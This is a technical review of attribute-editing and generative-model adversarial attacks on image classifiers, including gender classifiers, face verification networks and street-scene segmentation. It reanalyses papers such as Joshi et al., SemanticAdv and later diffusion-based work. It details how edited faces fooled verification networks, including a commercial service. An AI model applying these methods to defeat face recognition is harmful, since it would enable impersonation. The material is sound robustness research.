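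A large weight $\lambda$ removes too much information from the code and makes the pictures blurry, while a small one leaves the sliders with little effect. Lample and colleagues found it critical to raise $\lambda$ slowly, from 0 to 0.0001 over the first 500,000 training steps.

In *AttGAN*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2017) object to this constraint because attributes are closely tied to the rest of a face. They instead train their editor with three losses. The first penalises pixel differences between a photo and the editor's copy of it with unchanged attributes. The second uses a classifier to check that an edited picture shows the requested attributes. The third uses a discriminator that compares edited pictures with real photos.

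AttGAN's discriminator sharpens the images and also discourages the editor from producing adversarial noise. When He and colleagues removed it, the editor mostly returned the original face with some added noise, which was enough to satisfy the attribute classifier. They compare the result to an adversarial attack. An editor can therefore learn to produce adversarial noise by itself.

One AttGAN model handles 13 attributes. Fader Networks work less well with several attributes at once. He and colleagues found that the networks produced blurry pictures, and Joshi and colleagues report that their own multi-attribute versions were extremely prone to mode collapse unless they tuned the training carefully. Joshi and colleagues therefore also tried a cascade, feeding the output of one single-attribute Fader Network into the next. The cascaded pictures were less sharp because each pass loses some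 detail.

### One run of the search

The search starts from a photo $x$ and initial attribute values. Each round has five steps:

1. Convert each attribute value $a$ into the pair $(1 - a, a)$, the format that a Fader Network expects. No glasses is (1, 0) and glasses is (0, 1).
2. Pass the photo and these pairs through the editor, and pass the edited picture through the classifier.
3. Compute the adversarial loss from the classifier's scores.
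4. Backpropagate through the classifier, the editor and the conversion in step 1, which gives one slope per attribute, and update the attribute values.
5. Edit the original photo with the new values, and return the result if the classifier's label differs from its label for the original.

The loop also ends if the loss reaches zero or the search runs out of rounds. With AttGAN, the first step instead adds the changes to the photo's existing attributes and blocks changes to any attribute the attacker is not allowed to edit.

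For the loss, Joshi and colleagues adapt one by Carlini and Wagner, whose pixel attacks were a standard benchmark. They print it as

$$\max\Big(0,\ \max_{t \neq i} f(\tilde{x})_t - f(\tilde{x})_i\Big),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the edited picture, $i$ is the original label and $t$ runs over the other labels. This formula can't be the one they ran. If "female" is the correct label and scores 3 while "male" scores 1, the loss is $\max(0, 1 - 3) = 0$. The slopes are then zero as well, so the sliders never move. With the two terms swapped, the loss is 2 for this picture and falls to zero when "male" catches up, which also fits the stopping rule. The printed version is presumably a slip.

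Suppose the slope of the corrected loss is −1.5, meaning that one full unit of "glasses" would lower it by 1.5. The optimiser, Adam, used a learning rate of 0.01 and scales its steps by the recent size of the slope, so any steady slope moves the slider by about 0.01 per round. The loss reaches zero when $a$ is about 1.33, after roughly 134 rounds. The slider is then past the full "glasses" setting, and the editor receives the pair (−0.33, 1.33), although it saw only (1, 0) and (0, 1) during training.

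Adam also makes the search less dependent on slider strength than plain composition does. Its first step changes every control equally, so in the earlier toy editor the first pixel would move only 4 times as far as the second, instead of 16 times. Joshi and colleagues tried plain stochastic gradient descent and RMSProp too, and found that Adam succeeded most often and gave sharper pictures.

The loss doesn't penalise large edits, but the search stops at the classifier's first error, so it moves the sliders only as far along its path as needed to get just across the decision boundary.

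### Results on the gender classifier

Joshi and colleagues attacked 500 random photos from the CelebA test set. They compared their search with a simple alternative that tries ten random settings of the same sliders and keeps the one with the highest classification loss. The table gives the classifier's remaining accuracy, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

| Editor | Attributes | After the search | After the worst of ten random edits |
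|---|---|---|---|
| Fader, one attribute | Glasses | 52% | 89% |
| | Age | 35% | 96% |
| | Nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| Fader, three attributes | Glasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3% | 89% |
| | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1% | 81% |
| | Glasses, age, smile | 3% | 87% |
| Fader, cascade | Glasses, age, nose shape | 18% | 55.6% |
| | Age, nose shape, eye shape | 20% | 93% |
| AttGAN, five attributes | Glasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
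| AttGAN, six attributes | The same and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

The main text gives the classifier's accuracy on unaltered photos as 99.7%, but the appendix gives 95.6%. The higher figure would mean one or two errors among 500 photos, and the lower one about 22. Either way, there are far too few errors to explain the drops in accuracy shown in the table. The 96% accuracy after random age edits fits the higher figure slightly better, since accuracy on the worst of ten edits should hardly be higher than on the original photos.

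The random edits also help check whether blur alone causes the errors. They lose detail too, but with the single-attribute Fader Networks the classifier still labelled at least 89% of the photos correctly in all ten versions. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the classifier generally tolerates the reconstruction error. That seems right for these editors, so most of the errors in the single-attribute rows must come from where the search put the slider.

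The target model was small even for 2019, with three convolutional layers of 32, 64 and 128 filters followed by two fully connected layers. Its near-total failure is weak evidence about how larger networks would perform.

Joshi and colleagues repeated the Fader attacks on an age classifier with the same design. Attacks using one attribute reduced its accuracy to between 48% and 70%, those using three attributes to between 7% and 28%, and cascades to between 30% and 42%. The pattern is the same as for the gender classifier, but every type of attack left more photos correctly classified.

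### When ten random guesses beat the optimiser

With five AttGAN attributes, the gradient search left 352 of the 500 photos correctly classified, while ten random edits left only 164. For at least 188 photos, random sampling therefore found an error within the range that the gradient search missed. The gradient search alone would have made the classifier look more than twice as robust as it was. A failed search shows only that this optimiser found no error from this starting point, and the range may still contain many errors.

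Joshi and colleagues mention that random sampling beat the search in one case, but don't pursue it. They stress that adding the eyebrow slider lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points, and take this as evidence that more attributes make a stronger attack. However, random edits with only five attributes caused errors on 67.2% of the photos, more than the 60.6% the search reached with six. Many errors were therefore already possible without the eyebrow slider. Adding it may have enlarged the set of errors, but much of the improvement probably came from making errors easier for the optimiser to find.

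A cascade of the glasses, age and nose-shape editors shows a similar pattern. Changing only the nose reduced accuracy to 14%. The cascade could do the same by leaving glasses and age alone, so apart from the extra loss of detail, it should do at least as well. Yet it reduced accuracy only to 18%, a slightly worse result despite the larger allowed set.

In the single-attribute rows, the search instead beats random sampling, by a margin that looks too large. The nose-shape search found an error for about 86% of the photos, and random sampling for about 10%. If a share $p$ of the slider's range causes an error on a given photo, ten uniform draws find one with probability $1 - (1-p)^{10}$. If $p$ were the same for every photo on which the search succeeded, it would have to be about 1.2% to match the two percentages, or 0.07 units on a slider that runs from −3 to 3. That is strangely narrow for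 one smooth slider. More likely, the random values came from a narrower interval than the optimiser could search, in which case the comparison overstates the optimiser's advantage.

Searching a single slider hardly needs gradients. Trying 101 evenly spaced values between −3 and 3 would cover the range in steps of 0.06 and couldn't get stuck at a local optimum. Gradients become valuable with more sliders, because the same spacing on three would require about a million pictures.

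### The comparison with pixel attacks

The paper also compares the face edits with attacks on individual pixels and with a grid search over rotations and shifts. The best single-attribute attack reduced accuracy to 14%, and the best multi-attribute attack reduced it to 1%. Among the pixel attacks, the fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy to 91.6%, projected gradient descent to 26.2%, and the Carlini-Wagner attack to 0%. The grid search reduced it to 41%. Joshi and colleagues conclude that their attack is comparable to the state of the art and outperforms projected gradient descent.

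This conclusion is hard to accept because the pixel budget was so large. To make the comparison fair to the pixel attacks, Joshi and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 1.74, the largest change that any of their multi-attribute attacks made to a pixel value. One pixel that goes from pale skin to a dark glasses frame is enough to set such a maximum. They scaled the images from −1 to 1, so 1.74 is 87% of the full range, or 222 levels out of 255, compared with the common budget of 8 levels on CIFAR-10.

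A ball of this size contains a lower-contrast copy of every photo in the dataset, because reducing a photo's contrast so that its values run from −0.74 to 0.74 puts each value within 1.74 of the corresponding value in the photo at the center. The ball around a photo of a woman therefore contains a somewhat faded copy of every photo of a man, and a pixel attack could cause an "error" simply by swapping one person for another.

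Any competent search of this ball should bring accuracy close to zero, as the Carlini-Wagner attack did. Projected gradient descent left accuracy at 26.2%, probably because its settings were badly chosen, such as too few steps or steps too small for the ball. The fast gradient sign method result is even less informative, because a single step of 1.74 pushes most pixels to pure black or white. The comparison therefore gives no good reason to think that attribute edits are stronger than pixel changes. A search over one to six sliders can fool this classifier very often, which is an interesting result, but the best pixel attack fooled it every time.

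### Whether the edited faces were valid

The appendix restricts Fader attribute values to between −3 and 3 and AttGAN values to between −1 and 1, which Joshi and colleagues say keeps the generated images valid. This is a weak safeguard because the limits still leave the decoder plenty of room to extrapolate. At $a = 3$, the Fader decoder receives (−2, 3), far from the two pairs it saw in training. He and colleagues show smooth, natural changes in AttGAN for values between 0 and 1, which is only half of the permitted interval.

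Even ordinary edits with Fader Networks often look artificial. Lample and colleagues asked paid workers whether each picture they saw was a real photograph. The workers accepted 87% to 93% of the real photos. Among edited pictures, they accepted 79.0% after the editor opened or closed the mouth, 45.3% after it added or removed glasses, and 31.4% after it changed the smile. These edits used the normal on and off values, and the workers saw them at 64 by 64 pixels, which hides many defects. An adversarial search that moves the glasses slider past 1 is unlikely to produce more realistic pictures.

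Lample and colleagues didn't test whether people still recognised the person after an edit. They considered the test unnecessary because the unedited copies were so close to the originals. This closeness is some evidence that edits preserve identity, but not at the extreme slider values an attack can choose.

For a gender classifier, the most serious question is whether the edit changes the person's apparent gender. An editor can learn correlations between attributes from its training set. He et al. found that adding blond hair turned men into women in one older editor, and that adding a moustache turned women into men in two others. If the nose slider makes a woman's face look more masculine overall, the attack will exploit this, because it searches for any change that lowers the score for "female". The classifier's output of "male" may then match what most people would see. This is plausible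 for nose shape, which differs on average between men and women and was also by far the most effective single attribute.

AttGAN is partly protected against this because its attribute classifier checks all 13 attributes, including gender, so the training penalises an edit that adds a moustache and also changes the apparent gender. In the AttGAN paper's examples, women with an added moustache still look like women. AttGAN also disturbed the other attributes less than Fader Networks did, as measured by an independent classifier. The errors found with AttGAN are therefore probably more trustworthy than those found with the three-attribute Fader Networks, although the latter produced the most impressive numbers in the table.

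Human ratings could show how many of the errors are real, but Joshi and colleagues report none for their images. Their appendix notes that Song and colleagues, who had earlier attacked a gender classifier with a GAN, paid workers to check both the realism and the label of the results. Without such a check, the 1% figure is only how often the classifier agrees with the original labels, and its accuracy on valid edits could be much higher.

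Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that entangled attributes are an obstacle for the method. They also show faces with severe artefacts that the classifier still labels correctly, and ask whether "naturalness" might be a strong defence, an idea already behind the Defense-GAN method. Staying in the editor's range isn't enough to make an edit valid, because the editor produced these damaged faces and nobody would accept them as realistic photos.

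### Driving scenes and later work

An edit that can't easily change the correct label would avoid much of this trouble. Joshi and colleagues tried one by training an AttGAN on the time-of-day labels in Berkeley DeepDrive, a large collection of driving videos. The search could then change the lighting of a street scene without turning a car into another object. The appendix shows edited images in which the multiclass target model mistook cars for traffic signs or trucks, and trucks and signs for cars.

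These pictures show that such errors exist, but the appendix gives no success rates, so they could be typical or rare. They are arguably where the method best suits its purpose, though they have the least evidence behind them. The team also saw a constructive use for such editors. Its project page, Iowa State University's *Robustifying Machine Learning under Semantic Constraints*, lists a companion 2019 workshop paper on creating additional traffic images for training. Attacks through attribute changes have since moved beyond small gender classifiers. *SemanticAdv*, for example, applies them to face recognition and street-view images.

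## How the choice of search variable changes what the attack can reach

An image editor is a stack of layers, and an attacker can let the optimiser change the numbers at any point in the stack. Joshi and colleagues changed only the attribute values, which an ordinary user of the editor would set. The optimiser could instead change the thousands of internal numbers that the editor computes while producing a picture. These two options can reach very different sets of pictures, even with the same editor.

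*SemanticAdv* (2020) tried both options with the same editor and face-recognition networks. Changing an attribute value fooled the main network in 0.08% of cases, while changing the editor's internal numbers fooled it in up to 100%.

### Blending attributes and blending feature maps

The target models perform face verification, deciding whether two photos show the same person. A model turns each face into a vector, called an embedding, and accepts the pair if the distance between the embeddings is below a threshold $\kappa$. The attack edits a photo of one person until the model accepts it as a match for a photo of a specific second person.

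The editor is StarGAN, which takes a photo $x$ and a list $c$ of yes-or-no attributes. Each search starts from the photo's own attributes $c$ and a second list $c^{\text{new}}$ with one attribute flipped, such as blond hair instead of black. Attribute interpolation blends the two lists:

$$x^* = G(x, c^*), \qquad c^* = \alpha c + (1 - \alpha) c^{\text{new}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The search variable is a single number, $\alpha$, so the attack can reach only the images on a curve from the original hair colour to the new one.

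Feature-map interpolation does the blending inside the editor. StarGAN's encoder turns the photo and its attributes into a feature map, an array with a height, a width and a number of channels, and the decoder turns this array into a picture. The attack runs the encoder once with each attribute list and mixes the results:

$$x^* = G_{\text{dec}}(f^*), \qquad f^* = \beta \odot G_{\text{enc}}(x, c) + (1 - \beta) \odot G_{\text{enc}}(x, c^{\text{new}}).$$

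Here $\odot$ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The search variable $\beta$ has the same shape as the feature map, and each entry of $\beta$ can take any value from 0 to 1.

Suppose two entries of the feature map are (3, 1) when the hair is black and (5, 0) when it is blond. If both entries shared one blending value, the search could reach only points on the line segment between these two, such as (4, 0.5). With a separate value for each entry, it can reach the whole rectangle, including the corners (3, 0) and (5, 1), which mix one entry from each hair colour. A feature map with $n$ entries gives a box with $2^n$ corners, and the encoder computed only two of them.

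With so much freedom, the search could easily produce ragged pictures. The loss therefore has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\{\kappa, \Phi(x^*, x^{\text{tgt}})\} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}(\beta).$$

$\Phi$ is the distance between the embeddings of the edited photo and the target person's photo, so the first term stops falling once the network accepts the match. The second term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}(\beta) = \sum_{h,w} \|\beta_{h+1,w} - \beta_{h,w}\|_2^2 + \sum_{h,w} \|\beta_{h,w+1} - \beta_{h,w}\|_2^2,$$

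where $h$ and $w$ are the row and column, and each $\beta_{h,w}$ is a vector with one entry per channel. This term penalises neighbouring positions that blend differently, and so favours patches with a constant blend.

Before the feature-map search, the team also reduced the editor's reconstruction error. They looked for an input $x'$ whose unedited output $G(x', c)$ was as close as possible to the real photo, then gave the encoder $x'$ instead of the photo.

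### What the two searches achieved

The team drew 1,280 people from CelebA and paired each with a target person. They ran a separate search for each of 17 attributes, mostly facial expressions and hair colours, chosen because changing them preserves identity. The main target model was a ResNet-101, which is far larger than the gender classifier that Joshi and colleagues attacked.

The table gives the success rate at two thresholds. Without any attack, the network wrongly accepts about 1 in 1,000 pairs of different people at the looser threshold and about 1 in 10,000 at the stricter one.

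| What the search blends | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute value | 0.08% | 0.00% |
| First feature map after the last down-sampling | 99.38% | 59.53% |
| Second feature map after the last down-sampling | 100.00% | 98.44% |
| Last feature map before up-sampling | 100.00% | 99.45% |
| Feature map after the first up-sampling | 100.00% | 97.58% |
| Feature map after the second up-sampling | 99.69% | 73.52% |

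A rate of 0.08% is one pair out of 1,280, which is about how many should match by accident at the looser threshold. The attribute search therefore did roughly as well as no attack at all. The optimisation contributed nothing. In an appendix, the team flipped each attribute completely, without optimising anything, and got the same success rates on their four networks as with attribute interpolation (0.16%, 0.08%, 0.16% and 0.31%).

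The unedited reconstructions also fooled the networks in at most 0.23% of cases. Neither blur nor the attribute change itself can explain the success of the feature-map search, so it must come from the blending tensor $\beta$.

The team conjectures that the feature map works better because it has more dimensions, which give the search more freedom. This surely explains much of the difference, but the number of entries can't be the only factor, because success at the stricter threshold peaks in the middle of the editor and drops again at the finest feature map. The size of the box probably matters too. An entry of $\beta$ has no effect where the two feature maps agree. Close to the output, the maps may differ mainly where the pictures differ, such as around the mouth, so the search could hardly change the rest of the face.

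The results for individual attributes fit this explanation. At the stricter threshold, some edits to small regions, such as opening the mouth slightly or arching the eyebrows, succeeded less than half the time, while pale skin and glasses lost less of their effect. The team concludes that the networks are more robust to changes in local shape than in colour. But a change to the whole face also alters more of the feature map and gives the search a larger box, so the difference could come from the editor rather than the networks.

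### More search variables than pixel values

*SemanticAdv* also attacks a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The editor used here takes a map of the objects in the scene and inserts a new one, such as a car, next to a pedestrian. The search then blends the feature maps with and without the new object until the network makes the intended mistake. In one example the network failed to detect the pedestrian, and in another it labeled a cyclist as a pedestrian. The paper shows these as individual pictures and gives no success rate.

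The feature map in this editor has 1,024 channels at a resolution of 16 by 16, so $\beta$ has

$$16 \times 16 \times 1{,}024 = 262{,}144$$

entries. The picture is 256 by 256 pixels with three colours, or 196,608 values. The search therefore has a third more variables than a pixel attack on the same image.

This removes one of the main reasons to expect a generator's range to resemble a surface of realistic pictures. Six sliders limit the range to at most six dimensions, but 262,144 variables set no limit below the full dimension of pixel space. The range could still have far fewer dimensions than that, because the decoder may turn many different feature maps into the same picture, but somebody would have to measure it.

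The box, the smoothness term and the decoder still restrain the search. The decoder responds more strongly to some changes in $\beta$ than to others. As with the flow and diffusion models of Winkler and colleagues, this uneven response can keep the search near realistic pictures, but it sets no hard limit.

The smoothness term is also weaker than it looks, because it compares neighbouring positions within each channel but never compares channels with each other. A channel that alternates between 0 and 1 like a chessboard adds 480 to the penalty, 1 for each pair of neighbours. But the search can give each of the 1,024 channels its own blending value without any penalty, as long as that value is constant across the whole picture.

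### How the pictures looked and what they fooled

In a user study, 77 people saw an original photo and its adversarial version side by side for two seconds and chose which looked more reasonable, giving 2,620 answers in total. If nobody could tell the difference, people would choose the adversarial version half the time. They chose it in 39.1% of trials for the feature-map attack and 30.3% for the Carlini-Wagner pixel attack, each with a margin of about 2 points.

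These pictures had to satisfy an even stricter threshold than the two in the table, so they needed larger changes. At the looser threshold in the table, people chose the feature-map version in 45.4% of trials. The feature-map pictures look better than the pixel-attack ones, but people can still often tell that something is wrong. The study also didn't ask whether the face still looked like the original person. It might not, because the loss rewards any change that makes the face more like the target person according to the network. Choosing attributes that preserve identity doesn't guarantee that a free blend of feature maps will preserve it.

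The team then tested whether the attack is just pixel noise passed through a decoder. They generated pictures against their own ResNet-101 and submitted them to Face++, a commercial verification service, without using feedback from it. The feature-map pictures fooled the service in 67.7% of cases, against 37.2% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Editing the face before adding Carlini-Wagner noise gave 47.5%. The best pixel attack, which was designed to transfer between networks, reached 56.1%. These results suggest that the errors found by feature-map search are more often shared between networks. The advantage over the best pixel attack is harder to interpret, because that attack could change each pixel by at most 8 levels and the feature-map search had no such limit.

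The missing budget also affects the test against adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. The team trained a network on pixel attacks of up to 8 levels. It correctly identified 86.7% of faces when they were unaltered, 46.7% after a pixel attack of the same strength, and 10% after the feature-map attack. A network without this training identified none of the faces after the feature-map attack.

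This is weak evidence because the networks had to recognise only ten people. The team kept 10% of the photos for testing, and the reported percentages all fit a test set of 30 images. That would mean 14 correct answers after the pixel attack and 3 after the feature-map attack. The defence is still plausibly much less useful here, since the training prepared the network only for small pixel changes.

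### Why a slider could still fool a gender classifier

Attribute search failed almost completely in *SemanticAdv*, yet a single nose slider fooled the gender classifier on most photos. The tasks differ in several ways that make the gender attack easier. A gender classifier has only two answers, so any change that moves a photo across the boundary between them causes an error. A verification attack must make a face match a particular stranger, and only about one in a thousand strangers would match by chance.

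Joshi and colleagues also searched a wider range, letting Fader attributes go well past the editor's ordinary settings, while $\alpha$ only moves between two of those settings. Their classifier was much smaller, and *SemanticAdv* describes it as a "restricted binary classifier".

The nose slider changes evidence that a gender classifier probably uses, whereas the *SemanticAdv* attributes were meant to preserve identity, and a good verification network should mostly ignore them. This suggests that the direction of the available changes can matter more than their number.

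Joshi and colleagues studied the number of dimensions with a synthetic experiment. They shrank ten handwritten digits, one of each kind, to 10 by 10 pixels, and made 500 examples by adding random noise to them. A small network learned to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, with 99.6% accuracy on test data. Let $U$ be a matrix with $d = 100$ rows and $k$ columns, where the columns are perpendicular and have length 1. One attack adds a change from the $k$-dimensional subspace that these columns span:

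$$\tilde{x} = x + U U^\top \delta.$$

Another attack multiplies the image's components along the $k$ columns by adjustable factors, which resembles a small autoencoder:

$$\tilde{x} = U\, \mathrm{diag}(\delta)\, U^\top x.$$

In both cases, the network's accuracy fell as $k$ increased. The additive attack was stronger at every $k$, and adding a step that set negative pixel values to zero weakened both attacks. Joshi and colleagues infer, somewhat to their surprise, that more nonlinear transformations make weaker attacks. This probably doesn't hold in general, because StarGAN's decoder is far more nonlinear than either formula, and feature-map attacks through it succeeded almost every time.

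### A bound that depends on more than the number of attributes

Joshi and colleagues also prove a bound for a simplified version of the additive attack. The data form two round clouds of points, centred at $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $\langle \hat{w}, x \rangle$, where $\hat{w}$ has length 1. The attacker can make any change in the subspace that moves no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. Theorem 1 states that the share of points the attacker can get misclassified is at most

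$$\beta \le \exp\left(-\frac{\big(\langle \hat{w}, \theta^* \rangle - k \|U\|_{\infty,1} \|\hat{w}^\top U\|_\infty\, \epsilon\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

as long as the expression inside the inner brackets isn't negative. ($\beta$ is now an error rate and has nothing to do with the blending tensor.)

The proof bounds how far an attack can shift the classifier's score. It replaces the set of allowed changes with a larger but simpler one that limits each of the $k$ coordinates in the subspace separately. The shift over this set is at most $k \|U\|_{\infty,1} \|\hat{w}^\top U\|_\infty\, \epsilon$. The attack can therefore cause an error only at a point whose score was already that close to the boundary, and a standard bound on the tail of a normal distribution limits how many such points there are.

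Joshi and colleagues contrast this with an earlier result by Schmidt and colleagues for pixel attacks. They say that their exponent has $\sqrt{k}$ where the pixel result has $\sqrt{d}$, and conclude that the bound depends on the number of attributes instead of pixels. But the formula in the theorem multiplies $k$ by two norms. In the proof, $\|U\|_{\infty,1}$ is the largest possible sum of the absolute values of the entries of $U^\top v$ when no entry of $v$ exceeds 1 in absolute value. This norm can be as large as $\sqrt{dk}$, so the bound may still depend on the image dimension $d$.

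A worked case with $d = 100$ and $k = 6$ shows when the number of dimensions matters. Let $\hat{w}$ be a random direction of length 1. As in the fast gradient sign method, the best pixel attack uses only the signs of the weights, and it shifts the score by

$$\epsilon \|\hat{w}\|_1 \approx 100 \times 0.08\,\epsilon = 8\epsilon,$$

since the average weight has a size of about 0.08.

If the attack is restricted to a random six-dimensional subspace, and $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto it, a change $v$ in the subspace shifts the score by $\langle \hat{w}, v \rangle = \langle P\hat{w}, v \rangle$, which is at most $\|P\hat{w}\|_2 \|v\|_2$. The projection keeps about $\sqrt{6/100} \approx 0.24$ of the length of $\hat{w}$. No pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, so $v$ has length at most $\sqrt{100}\,\epsilon = 10\epsilon$. The shift is therefore at most about $2.4\epsilon$, or about $\sqrt{k}\,\epsilon$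 for a $k$-dimensional subspace. This makes $\sqrt{k}$ the right scale for a random subspace, even though the theorem doesn't contain it.

The difference between $2.4\epsilon$ and $8\epsilon$ can have a large effect on the error rate. If the correct class has an average score of $10\epsilon$ with a standard deviation of $2\epsilon$, the pixel attack causes errors on about 16% of points and the subspace attack on less than 0.01%.

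But all of this protection disappears if the subspace contains the vector $\mathrm{sign}(\hat{w})$, which moves every pixel in the direction the classifier is most sensitive to. The attacker can then make the same change as the best pixel attack under the same limit $\epsilon$, and the shift is $8\epsilon$ again. This is true even if the subspace has only one dimension.

In this extreme case, with $k = 1$ and a column proportional to $\mathrm{sign}(\hat{w})$, the two norms in the theorem are 10 and 0.8, and their product gives the correct shift of $8\epsilon$. For the random subspace, $\|U\|_{\infty,1}$ is about 20 and $\|\hat{w}^\top U\|_\infty$ about 0.16, so the theorem's upper bound on the shift is about $6 \times 20 \times 0.16\,\epsilon \approx 19\epsilon$. This is eight times the $2.4\epsilon$ derived above and more than the $8\epsilon$ an attacker with full control of the pixels can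 achieve. The bound is correct but too loose here to show that having few attributes makes a classifier safer.

Real editors and classifiers aren't linear, so these numbers don't apply to faces. But the linear case does suggest why one slider could be nearly useless against an identity network and very effective against a gender classifier. How much an attacker can do with only one slider depends heavily on how strongly the target model responds to it.

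### Moving the search from the latent code towards the pixels

Attributes and feature maps are two of many places where a search can intervene. Čermák and Adam (2021), in *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, treat the place as a dial. They split a decoder $D$ into a first part $D_1$ and a second part $D_2$, and add a perturbation $p$ between them:

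$$x = D_2\big(D_1(z_0) + p\big),$$

where $z_0$ is the latent code of the original image. If $D_1$ does nothing, $p$ changes the latent code. If $D_2$ does nothing, $p$ changes the pixels directly, and the method becomes an ordinary pixel attack.

The perturbed array $D_1(z_0) + p$ doesn't have to be one that $D_1$ could produce. The search can therefore reach any output of $D_2$, which may include pictures the full decoder would never make. Moving the split towards the pixels can only enlarge this set. For any picture reachable from an earlier split, the decoder computes some array at the later split, and a perturbation there can produce the same array. At the last split the set contains every possible image, and the decoder no longer constrains the search. *SemanticAdv* doesn't follow this pattern because each of its feature maps is confined to its own box.

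Čermák and Adam look for the picture closest to the original that the classifier still gets wrong. In their ImageNet experiments, they started from a picture of broccoli and moved it step by step towards a picture of an animal while keeping the label "broccoli". If a step would lose that label, the algorithm moves back along it until the label returns. They call this an inexact projection, and the set it projects onto is the set of misclassified pictures. The candidates stay in the decoder's range because each one is an output of the decoder, as in the face-editor attack.

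In Čermák and Adam's pictures of a bird, perturbing the first intermediate layer turned the bird completely black and made the background uniform, while perturbing the third made changes almost as fine as pixel noise. They prefer the second layer as a compromise, where many changes had a recognisable meaning, such as a longer beak or a different texture of fur. The starting picture also affected the results more in early layers. Starting from a whitish broccoli produced whiter results with the first layer but made hardly any difference with the third. These examples are hand-picked, and their realism was not measured.

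Čermák and Adam compared the attack restricted to the decoder's range with the Carlini-Wagner pixel attack on handwritten digits. When the restricted attack could aim for any wrong label, its images were on average about twice as far from the originals, in Euclidean distance, as those of the pixel attack. Against a network with adversarial training, they were about 1.3 times as far away. Čermák and Adam attribute the gap to the decoder, which doesn't restrict the pixel attack. However, the restricted attack's changes were concentrated around the edges of the digits, while the pixel attack on the ordinary network scattered them over the whole image.

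The method can only perturb images that the decoder can represent, a drawback the paper acknowledges. The digit experiments avoided this problem by attacking generated images, but the animal experiments had to encode real photos first, so the search began from imperfect copies.

### Adding a generated difference to the original photo

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoid the imperfect copy by using the decoder only to produce a change. They encode the photo $x_0$ as $z_s = E(x_0)$, search over another latent code $z$, and compute

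$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + G(z) - G(z_s),$$

clipping the result to permitted pixel values. If $z = z_s$, the two decoder outputs cancel and the result is the original photo, with every detail intact. Suppose that a pixel has the value 120 in the photo, 110 in the decoder's copy and 130 in the edited copy. An attack that used the decoder's output directly would return 130, which mixes an edit of 20 levels with a reconstruction error of 10. The new method adds only the edit and returns 140.

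The attack has access only to the target model's predicted label. It starts from a latent code on the boundary between two labels, tries small random changes around it, and uses the resulting labels to estimate which way the boundary faces. It then searches along a semicircle for a boundary point closer to $z_s$, and repeats the process. When Khine and colleagues used the decoder's output directly, the images were blurry, with distorted colours and missing detail.

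An attack on a gender classifier shows the same limit. LPIPS measures the distance between images using a network's features, and lower values mean the images look more alike. An older method searches the latent space of a face generator and returns the generator's output directly. After 1,000 queries to the classifier, its LPIPS was 0.052, better than the new method's 0.111. After 10,000 queries, the older method had improved only to 0.037, while the new one had reached 0.010. One would expect this if reconstruction error limits how low the older method's LPIPS can go, however long it searches.

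When forcing a ResNet-50 to predict a chosen label, Khine and colleagues' method produced perturbations 1.7 times smaller than those of HSJA, the best competing pixel attack in their table. After 10,000 queries, the average Euclidean distance was 12.8 for their method and 21.6 for HSJA. They report a sixfold improvement over the state of the art, but that figure compares their method with CGBA, another pixel attack, which had a distance of 77.9. In the easier task of causing any error on a vision transformer, CGBA had the smaller distance, 1.7 against 3.1, although the new method scored slightly better on LPIPS.

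Adding the reconstruction error $x_0 - G(z_s)$ restores detail, but it usually puts the final picture outside the decoder's range. Since $z_s$ is fixed for a given photo, the reachable set is the decoder's range shifted by this error, apart from clipping. The shifted pictures are not guaranteed to look natural. The error contains the photo's fine details, which stay even if the edit removes the object they belonged to. Suppose that a pixel on a dark glasses frame has the value 20 in the photo, 60 in the decoder's blurry copy, and 190 in the edited copy without glasses. The result is $20 + 190 - 60 = 150$ instead of 190, so a faint outline of the frame remains on the skin. This should matter less for the small changes that the attack usually ends with than for a visible edit such as removing glasses.

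Khine and colleagues also claim that the method expands the search space to as many as $2k$ dimensions, where $k$ is the dimension of the latent space. They prove that the set of all differences $G(y) - G(x)$, in which both latent codes can vary, has at most $2k$ dimensions. This upper limit doesn't prove that the set has more than $k$. More importantly, an attack on one photo varies only one of the two codes. The fixed code only shifts the set, which doesn't change its dimension, so the search still has at most $k$ dimensions. Any advantage over a strict latent search therefore has to come from the restored detail or the search procedure.

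## Diffusion models in the role of the generator

The editors and decoders in the earlier attacks produce a picture in one pass through a network, while a diffusion model takes many passes, one for each denoising step. Its pictures are usually far better than those of a Fader Network, but an attacker has to map a real photo into the denoising process and compute a gradient through it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, catalogue 18 papers on diffusion-based attacks on image classifiers. They sort attacks by how they use the diffusion model: the attacker can change its latent, steer its denoising with a classifier's gradient, or just use it to render pictures.

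### Turning a photo into noise and back

Stable Diffusion's central network takes a noisy latent array $z_t$, the step number $t$ and a text prompt $c$, and predicts the noise in the array, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$. Many attacks use DDIM sampling (short for denoising diffusion implicit model), which adds no fresh randomness along the way, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture. In the form that Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, give it, one step uses this prediction, written $e_t$ for short, to compute

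$$\hat z_0 = \big(z_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\; e_t\big) \big/ \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}, \qquad z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_{t-1}}\; e_t.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is near 1 for a clean latent and near 0 for pure noise. The left formula estimates the clean latent, and the right one adds back slightly less noise than before.

DDIM inversion runs these steps in reverse, from the photo towards noise. Reversing a step exactly would require the network's prediction at $z_t$, but $z_t$ is not yet known. Inversion therefore uses the prediction at $z_{t-1}$ and assumes that the two predictions are nearly equal. *DIA* (2025) describes this as a linearisation.

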